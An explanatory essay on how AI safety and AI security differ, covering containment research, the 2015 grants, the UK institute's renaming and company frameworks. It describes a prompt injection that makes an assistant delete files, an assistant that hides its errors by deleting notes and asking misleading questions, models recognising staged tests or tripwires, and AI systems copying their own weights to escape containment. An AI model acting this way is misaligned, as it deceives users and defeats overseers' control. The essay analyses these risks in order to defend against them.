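Older engineering fields usually separate accidents from attacks. Qi and colleagues describe aviation safety as including maintenance standards and operating procedures, and aviation security as including passenger screening and reinforced cockpit doors. Safety and security can conflict. In March 2015 a Germanwings co-pilot used a reinforced door to lock out the captain and crashed the plane, killing all 150 people on board.

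Early technical work on AI safety dealt with accidents. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) defined these as "unintended and harmful behavior" that may result from poor design.

Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025), in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, use the example of Alice sending Bob a message to show why accidents and attacks call for different tools. Alice can add a checksum, a number calculated from the message, to detect random errors in transmission. A checksum does not protect against an attacker, who can change the message and calculate a new one. For that, Alice needs an authentication code, calculated from the message and a secret key that only she and Bob have.

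Neither tool helps if Alice makes a mistake before she sends the message. If she orders 100 tonnes of gravel instead of 10, her order will still pass both the checksum and the authentication check. An AI system with the wrong goal, such as the dirt-dumping vacuum cleaner in the 2015 agenda, poses the same problem.

Qi and colleagues also describe a mathematical difference. Let *L*(θ, *x*) be the harm that a system with settings θ does in situation *x*. Safety engineers typically look for the settings that minimise average harm over the situations *D* that normally occur:

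min over θ of the average of *L*(θ, *x*) for *x* drawn from *D*

Security engineers minimise the worst harm in any situation *A* that an attacker can create:

min over θ of the maximum of *L*(θ, *x*) for *x* in *A*

Protecting an AI system from attackers can make it less reliable in ordinary use. Randomized smoothing, for instance, helps a network resist images altered to fool it, but makes it less accurate on ordinary images. A hidden watermark in AI-generated text, by contrast, helps to identify text from people who aren't hiding its source, but a determined attacker can remove it by rewriting the text.

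Neither formula fully covers an AI system that searches for a high score. There may be no attacker, but the average over normal situations is misleading because the system's own choices determine which situations occur. Even a goal that is wrong by accident can therefore require worst-case thinking.

### Where the definitions conflict

Qi and colleagues distinguish AI safety from security mainly by what each protects. Safety protects the outside world from the system, and security protects the system from malicious outsiders. Lin and colleagues distinguish them by intention, with safety covering unintended harm and security covering deliberate attacks and misuse.

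These definitions conflict when a criminal openly asks a model for malicious code and the model writes it. Qi and colleagues treat preventing malicious use as a safety goal, because the harm falls on the outside world. Nobody has tampered with the model, so their definition of security doesn't cover the case. Lin and colleagues place intentional misuse under security, but their formal definition of AI security concerns attacks on a system's "data, algorithms, or operations", and a request for code is hardly an attack on any of these.

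If the criminal has to use a jailbreak first, the two papers agree more closely. Qi and colleagues would then call the broken safeguard a security failure and the resulting harm a safety failure. This explains why people disagree about jailbreaks that only produce useless instructions for a bomb. Nobody outside the system is in much danger, but the safeguard has still failed, and the same safeguard might be used on a more capable model.

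Both papers classify misaligned AI as a safety issue. Lin and colleagues count only human intention, so they treat an AI system that deliberately pursues a bad goal as an unintended failure. In *AI security has finally become an AI safety concern*, a specialist in adversarial machine learning similarly describes safety issues as cases where a model harms people "intentionally or unintentionally".

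Agreement on whether AI safety is a branch of cybersecurity does not look close. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) found no consensus on what makes a research topic part of AI safety. Calling work "safety" or "security" can still affect who gets money and attention. Qi and colleagues point to a US National Science Foundation programme on safe learning systems that excluded research on securing them against adversaries. They also searched a technical report on Meta's Llama models and found "safety" 299 times and "security" five times.

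In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Center for AI Policy's *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025) warned that this might reflect a dangerous narrowing of focus. It noted that Chinese uses one word, *ānquán*, for both safety and security. Russian does too, and Qi and colleagues recall that negotiators in nuclear weapons talks had to make clear which they meant. The United States could share safety technology more easily than security technology, which might have revealed American weaknesses.

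### One deleted folder, three causes

A user gives an AI assistant access to a computer, and it deletes a folder of research notes. It could run exactly the same command, with the same permissions, for quite different reasons:

- An attacker's message. The user asks for a summary of new emails, and one of them contains a prompt injection telling the assistant to delete the folder.
- An unclear request. The user writes "clear out the old project", meaning the temporary files, and the assistant deletes everything.
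- A goal of its own. In training, the assistant earned a higher score whenever reviewers found no mistakes, and it learned to hide them. It has made an error in the notes and deletes them so that nobody will notice.

Qi's and Lin's groups would both call the attacker's message a security problem that leads to harm, and the other two cases safety problems. An ordinary security department would also recognise the assistant that hides its mistakes as a security problem, because it resembles an employee who uses legitimate access to destroy evidence, a threat companies already guard against.

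The unclear request is different because nobody meant harm and the user had authorised a deletion. Calling it a breach of an unwritten policy against deleting anything the user still needs would make every misunderstanding a security flaw, and "security" would mean little more than software doing what people want. Thacker's label covers all three cases only if "security" has this broad meaning, so the claim that AI safety is part of cybersecurity is wrong as a description of the work involved.

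Several of the methods nevertheless help in more than one case:

| Method | Attacker's message | Unclear request | Goal of its own |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separating instructions from data, as CaMeL does | Prevents the deletion | No help, because the instruction came from the user | No help, because no outside text misled the assistant |
| Training the assistant to ask when a request is unclear | Little help | Best remedy | Little help, because the assistant knows what the user wants |
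| Correcting what training rewards | Little help | Some help | Best remedy, if the developer notices the fault |
| Read-only access to the folder | Prevents the deletion | Prevents it, but also prevents the clean-up | Prevents the deletion |
| Asking the user to confirm | Helps if the user reads the question | Helps | Helps if the question is honest |
| Backups | Help if the attacker can't reach them | Help | Help if the assistant can't reach them |

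The last two rows show what security engineers can add to a familiar precaution. If the assistant deletes the wrong files because a request was unclear, the computer's recycle bin is a good enough backup. But an attacker could tell the assistant in a message to empty the bin, and an assistant trying to hide its mistakes might empty it without being told to. In those cases, the backup has to be somewhere the assistant has no permission to change. An assistant trying to hide something could also ask the user a misleading question, such as "Delete temporary files?", so a separate program should show the user the actual list of files.

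Testing differs even more. If a developer tries 3,000 typical requests and sees no wrong deletions, the true rate for such requests is probably below 0.1%. This is useful evidence about misunderstandings but very little evidence about attacks, because attackers don't send typical requests, so the developer also needs a red team.

An assistant with a goal of its own might delete files only when it has made a mistake and expects nobody to notice. According to *Parallels*, Christiano proposed that a red team invent believable situations in which a system would fail disastrously. The developer would add each such situation to the training material and repeat the process until the red team found no more. Even then, the developer could not be sure whether training had removed the assistant's goal or only taught it to recognise staged situations.

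## Did one heading help research or blur it?

A deleted folder calls for different safeguards depending on whether an attacker, an unclear request or the assistant's own goal caused the deletion. The security part of the 2015 agenda has a similar problem, because its three tasks involve different adversaries:

| | Protecting AI systems | Defending computers with AI | Containing an AI system |
|---|---|---|---|
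| What needs protection | The AI system, its weights and its users | Computers and networks of any kind | Everything outside the container, and the test results |
| Adversary | A person, a group or a state | A person, a group or a state | The AI system itself |
| Is the adversary authorised? | Usually not, though it may be an employee or a customer | Usually not | Yes, because the operators chose to run it |
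| What counts as success | Attacks fail or cost more than they are worth | Defenders find and repair flaws before anyone exploits them | The system does its work and affects the world only through permitted channels |
| Can people repair a failure? | Often, but not the theft of weights | Usually, but not the loss of secrets | Possibly not, if the system has copied itself elsewhere |

If somebody poisons a hospital's image classifier, the hospital can retrain it on clean data. A company with the Heartbleed bug can install the patch and issue new keys, although it can't take back what strangers have already read. But an AI system that had copied itself onto machines its operators didn't know about could go on doing harm and might resist attempts to stop it. None of the incidents Anthropic reported in 2026 came close to this.

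The need for containment is largely independent of the need for the other work under the heading. If nobody attacked computers, there would be little need to protect AI systems or build automatic defences, but operators would still want to contain AI systems that might behave badly. If developers knew how to build AI systems that reliably do what people want, containment would lose most of its purpose, but computers would still need protection from thieves and spies.

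### An adversary with permission

A contained AI system has its operators' permission to run, so it is hard to call it one of the agenda's "unauthorized parties". A security engineer might reply that permission covers particular actions, so a system may be authorized to run but not to use the network.

This reply doesn't deal with the rest of the definition, because when an AI system escapes, nobody has manipulated it. It isn't clear that the escape has to be intentional either. The system in the Super Mario example breaks out only because its training rewards high scores and higher ones are available outside the game.

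Russell and colleagues suggested containers as a fallback in case validity and control remain unsolved. *A survey of research questions for robust and beneficial AI* also recommends additional safeguards for testing any potential superintelligence, even if both problems seem to have been dealt with adequately. This is sensible, because developers could be wrong to think they had solved them. The container becomes a permanent precaution, but it still guards against the builder's own mistakes.

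### Defences that work against both

Many defences work without anyone knowing who the adversary is. Suppose a company runs a coding agent in a virtual machine that can connect to only two approved servers. If a prompt injection tells the agent to send the company's code to an attacker, the virtual machine blocks the connection. It would also block the connection if the agent tried to send the code because of a fault in its training, and the operators can find out the cause later.

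Prompt injection also makes it harder to separate outside attackers from inside ones. The attacker is an outsider without permission, but acts through an agent that has it. An engineer who planned only for outsiders might trust everything the agent does, and the attacker relies on that trust.

Similarly, an intruder and a misbehaving AI system may both want to erase the record of what they did. A log on a separate machine that accepts new entries but no changes protects against both. The survey also describes limited input and output channels as relevant both to ordinary hacking and to an AI system that tries to persuade people to let it out.

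Malware analysts had experience with containers long before 2015. Konrad Rieck's group, for example, used them to record how malicious programs behave. Some malware checks for signs that it is running in a virtual machine and behaves harmlessly if it finds them. One of the survey's questions is whether an AI system could run in a virtual environment without being able to tell. Anyone working on that question could learn from the malware analysts.

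Roman Yampolskiy had already worked in both fields. In 2006 he and two colleagues published two papers on detecting intrusions with AI. Ten years later, Babcock and colleagues, including Yampolskiy, cited both papers when they proposed alarms that would go off if an AI system tried to break out of its container.

Limits on outgoing data slow the copying of model weights, whether the sender is a thief or the model itself. At one megabyte per second, the transfer adds about 86 gigabytes a day to outgoing traffic, which a monitor has a good chance of noticing. But this limit does very little against an AI system that is trying to do something other than copy itself, since a ten-kilobyte message to an accomplice would take a hundredth of a second.

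Considering the tasks together can also reveal conflicts between them. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (Critch and Krueger, 2020) proposed research on "reimplementation security", or preventing people from modifying a powerful AI system in ways that make it dangerous. Its suggestions included scrambling the program so that others can run it but not easily understand it, and letting developers experiment without seeing all the source code.

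Critch and Krueger warned that a powerful AI system could use the same techniques to prevent anyone from correcting it. A team that worried only about thieves might overlook this danger, because it would consider it a success if nobody could alter the system. A team also responsible for control would ask who can still make changes, and whether the AI system could obtain their keys.

### Different work, different measures

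The tasks share tools but differ in other ways. Babcock and colleagues considered AI containment a special case of running untrusted code, and named malware containment as the closest well-studied field. But they found that the two have significantly different requirements, and that no existing mechanism was quite adequate for containing AI.

One difference is that a malicious program is already running code that its writer chose, while an AI system may start as a collection of numbers inside somebody else's program, with no way to run its own code. Babcock and colleagues suggested that it might gain this ability by "thinking about" a number too large for the space that the program has set aside for it. This could trigger a memory error that the system then exploits, a risk that few malware analysts have to consider.

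The tasks also need people with different expertise. Work on attacks against learned models requires statistics and optimisation, while finding software flaws requires skill in reading unfamiliar code. The survey's questions on psychological containment would suit someone who knows how the military screens and monitors the people who handle nuclear weapons.

Progress is easiest to measure in cyber defence. DARPA's organisers planted 63 flaws in real software and counted how many the contestants found. Researchers who attack AI agents can report how many of their attempts succeed, although that number depends on how hard they try. Containment has no comparable score, because operators want to know whether a container would hold a system more capable than any they have tested, and they cannot be sure of that from past tests.

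### What the 2015 grants paid for

The Future of Life Institute's call for proposals referred applicants to the survey, which has about three pages of questions on containment. If the security heading encouraged new work, some of it should appear among the funded projects. The institute's *$11M AI safety research program launched* describes 37 projects, chosen from nearly 300 applications, that were to receive about $7 million from Elon Musk and Open Philanthropy. Its later page, *2015 AI Safety Grant Program*, gives the amount as $6.5 million.

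Of the 37 grants, 32 went to research projects and four to conferences or education. The largest listed grant outside the research projects was $1.5 million for a centre at Oxford and Cambridge to study AI policy.

Only one of the 37 summaries is clearly about the agenda's security tasks. In it, Benjamin Rubinstein proposed software tools for testing how well learning systems withstand attackers who try to mislead a finished model or poison its training data. None of the summaries is about building containers or using AI to defend computers. Rubinstein mentioned systems that protect critical infrastructure, but as something an attacker might fool.

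Several other projects come close to security without quite belonging there:

| Project leader | Resemblance to security | Why it is different |
|---|---|---|
| Adrian Weller | AI agents that police other AI agents, report unusual activity and perhaps set traps | Presented as a way to uphold ethical standards, with no container |
| Fuxin Li | Changes to an image that people cannot see but that mislead a network | No attacker |
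| Thomas Dietterich | Detecting situations that the designers did not foresee | No attacker |
| Michael Wellman | Searching for weaknesses that trading programs could exploit | Protects financial markets, not computers |
| Brian Ziebart | Preparing for the worst data consistent with past experience | The adversary is a mathematical device |

Weller's project is the closest to containment. An agent that watches for unusual behaviour could serve as one of the survey's tripwires, and Weller also planned to consider whether such agents should be allowed to act against offenders. Counting his project as security would bring the total to two out of 37.

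Verification, another of the agenda's four headings, did better. Alex Aiken proposed to build a system that proves its own inference methods correct. André Platzer wanted to extend a tool that had already helped verify a collision avoidance system for aircraft. Ramana Kumar planned to implement simple agents that use proofs to decide whether to modify themselves.

The small number of security projects is weak evidence that the heading failed to interest researchers. About one application in eight succeeded. If five teams had proposed work on containment, each with an average chance of success, the probability that none won would have been about 51%. With 20 such proposals, it would have been about 7%. Open Philanthropy could not publish the rejected proposals, so outsiders don't know how many there were.

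The funding conditions may also have discouraged some applicants. The organisers told finalists that proposals for less than $100,000 were more likely to succeed, and building and testing container software could easily cost more than that. Several strong proposals from leading institutions dropped out between rounds. Open Philanthropy's list of promising directions included transparency and forecasting but not security.

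Cyber defence needed the institute's grants less than containment did. DARPA paid $8.5 million to the top three teams in the final of its 2025 contest, more than the institute's entire first round of grants. Governments and companies pay for cyber defence because attacks already cost them money, whereas hardly anybody in 2015 had an AI system that seemed to need containing. Grouping both under "security" could easily lead a funder to conclude that the whole field already had plenty of money, even though containment had almost none. There is no sign that any funder reasoned this way.

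### Attacks on learning, split between two projects

Adversarial examples belong under both security and validity, but the agenda leaves them out. In the grants programme, Li and Rubinstein each worked on part of the problem.

Li treated it as a question of reliability. He noted in his summary that tiny changes to an image can greatly increase a network's error rate. He planned to estimate how confident the network should be, based on how far an input is from the kind of data it handles well. A robot could then avoid a dangerous movement when the network's confidence is low.

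Rubinstein treated it as a question of attack. He wanted to express attacks as optimisation problems, which a computer can solve in small steps:

*x* ← *P*(*x* + η·∇*D*(*x*))

Here *x* is whatever the attacker can change, such as an image or some of the training data. *D* measures the damage, and the attacker moves *x* a small distance η along the gradient of *D*. If this exceeds what the attacker can do, *P* returns *x* to the nearest permitted value. For example, if the attacker may brighten a pixel by at most 0.01 and the step brightens it by 0.012, *P* reduces the change to 0.01. The computer then repeats the process. Rubinstein planned to have software calculate the gradients automatically from a learning program's code, so that one tool could test many kinds of learning system.

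Li's safeguard would need a test like Rubinstein's. An attacker who knows that a robot stops when its confidence is low will look for an image that the network misclassifies with high confidence, like the panda image that was labelled a gibbon. A confidence estimate could work well in unfamiliar weather and still fail against such an attacker. Neither project's summary mentions testing its methods with the other's.

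The agenda isn't much to blame for this division, since researchers in reliability and in security had different conferences and habits long before 2015. But if it had named the problem under either heading, with a reference to the other, it could have helped the two groups find each other's work.

### The people behind the containment paper

The clearest link between the agenda and later work on containment is the people involved. The survey lists János Kramár, who had helped draft the agenda, and James Babcock among those who contributed research ideas. A year later, Kramár, Babcock and Yampolskiy wrote *The AGI Containment Problem*. They thanked Victoria Krakovna and Evan Hefner, who had also given feedback on the survey, for their comments.

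Some of the ideas match closely. The survey calls for a debugger that can examine a program inside a virtual machine without being open to attack by that program, and Babcock and colleagues proposed "hardened debuggers" for the same purpose. Both documents recommend red teams and containers that developers will find convenient, and both warn that an AI system could alter its logs.

But Babcock and colleagues cited neither the agenda nor the survey. The earlier containment work they named was Yampolskiy's 2012 article, Paul Christiano's 2010 essay on encrypted boxes for AI, and Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2002 AI-box game. They thanked Effective Altruism Ventures and Jaan Tallinn, a founder of Skype and the Future of Life Institute, for funding. In *Human ≠ AGI* (2020), Yampolskiy also thanked Musk and the institute for partly funding his work on AI safety. He is not listed among the 37 project leaders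 of 2015, so this support probably reached him some other way.

None of this proves the heading caused the work. It is at least as likely that people already interested in containment got it into the agenda and then kept working on it. Rubinstein's project also followed earlier work. In 2008, seven years before the agenda, he and Marco Barreno were among the researchers who showed how to poison a spam filter. A heading can still help people who already care about a subject by making it look respectable to funders and colleagues, but that effect rarely shows up in acknowledgements and reference lists.

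### How later agendas divided the tasks

In June 2016, 17 months after the agenda, Amodei and colleagues published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which became by far the better known of the two. Christiano, one of its six authors, had one of the 2015 grants. All five of the paper's main problems concern accidents. *Concrete Problems* describes the agenda as covering several other topics and discussing accidents more briefly.

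Amodei and colleagues listed security and abuse separately, among related problems such as privacy and fairness. In a footnote, they explained that security concerns attacks on a legitimate learning system, such as a criminal fooling a face recognition program, while abuse concerns attacks by a system that a criminal controls, such as a program trained to break into websites. The 2015 agenda had put both under security.

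"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" discusses containment in its section on reward hacking, where an AI system gets a high score in a way its designers did not intend. In one example, a system finds a memory error in the program that calculates its score and uses it to raise that score. The paper cites Babcock's paper for the idea of protecting the score through containment, by separating the system from it with a sandbox, a restricted environment for running programs.

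They also proposed tripwires, though not quite the kind in the survey, which were meant to detect signs of an escape. Developers would deliberately leave a plausible weakness that a system with the right goals would not exploit, and stop any system that exploited it. Amodei and colleagues acknowledged that a capable system might recognise the trap and do something less obvious. The list no longer included AI for cyber defence.

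*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021) summarises the 2015 agenda as a source of ideas on robustness, machine ethics, economic impact "and more". The paper itself places adversarial examples under robustness, hidden backdoors under monitoring, and AI for cyber defence in a part about the wider setting in which people use AI. Critch and Krueger's 29 research directions include security in their own sense, which concerns unsafe modifications, but have no general security heading.

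The next agendas kept most of the topics under the 2015 heading but stopped grouping them together, so any confusion the heading caused didn't last long among the people who wrote them.

### From Safety to Security in Britain

In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, announced the change at the Munich Security Conference. The institute was to concentrate on serious risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and not on bias or freedom of speech. It also gained a team on criminal misuse, shared with the Home Office, but Kyle maintained that the institute's work would not change.

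The AI Security Institute still uses both words, describing its aim as making advanced AI "safe, secure and beneficial". It has recently run large experiments on how AI models persuade people, and it also measures how well models carry out cyberattacks. It found that two leading models whose weights anyone can download performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months.

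The "security" in the institute's name now refers mainly to protecting the country from AI, whereas the agenda's definition was about protecting AI from people. The institute also does some work on protecting AI, including the poisoning experiments with 250 documents. The British government has grouped attacks using AI with loss of control under the word "security", but it has left ordinary cyber defence to the National Cyber Security Centre, which the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) lists separately from the institute among its publishers.

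In June 2025, the United States renamed its AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a name that includes neither "safety" nor "security".

### Theft, misuse and loss of control

The large AI companies publish frameworks that state which dangerous abilities they test for and what safeguards they will apply. They revise these documents often. The versions from 2025 separate theft, misuse and loss of control as follows:

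| Framework | Theft of the model | Misuse by people | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Security controls | Safeguards against malicious users | Safeguards against a misaligned model |
| Anthropic, May 2025 | A security standard | A deployment standard | A written case that the risk from misaligned goals is acceptable, for models above a certain research ability |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Security levels based on RAND's | Limits on how the company releases the model | Monitoring of the model's written reasoning, as a first approach |

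In these frameworks, "security" mostly means preventing theft, which is only part of protecting an AI system. The companies treat an AI system that might escape as a misalignment problem. This places it close to the agenda's headings of validity and control, for which containment was a fallback. The agenda welcomed the ability to find software flaws as a tool for defenders, but the frameworks treat it as a danger because criminals could use it too.

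This division is clearer than the agenda's, and it lets a company give each problem to people with the right skills. But the safeguards still depend on one another. If a company fails to prevent theft, it also loses much of its protection against misuse, because a thief can retrain the model.

A model that tries to copy its own weights is both a theft problem and a containment problem. The controls against theft might stop it, but their designers usually assume that a thief has to break in first. A model that helps run a company's computers may already have a password for the machines that store its weights, and permission to move very large files.
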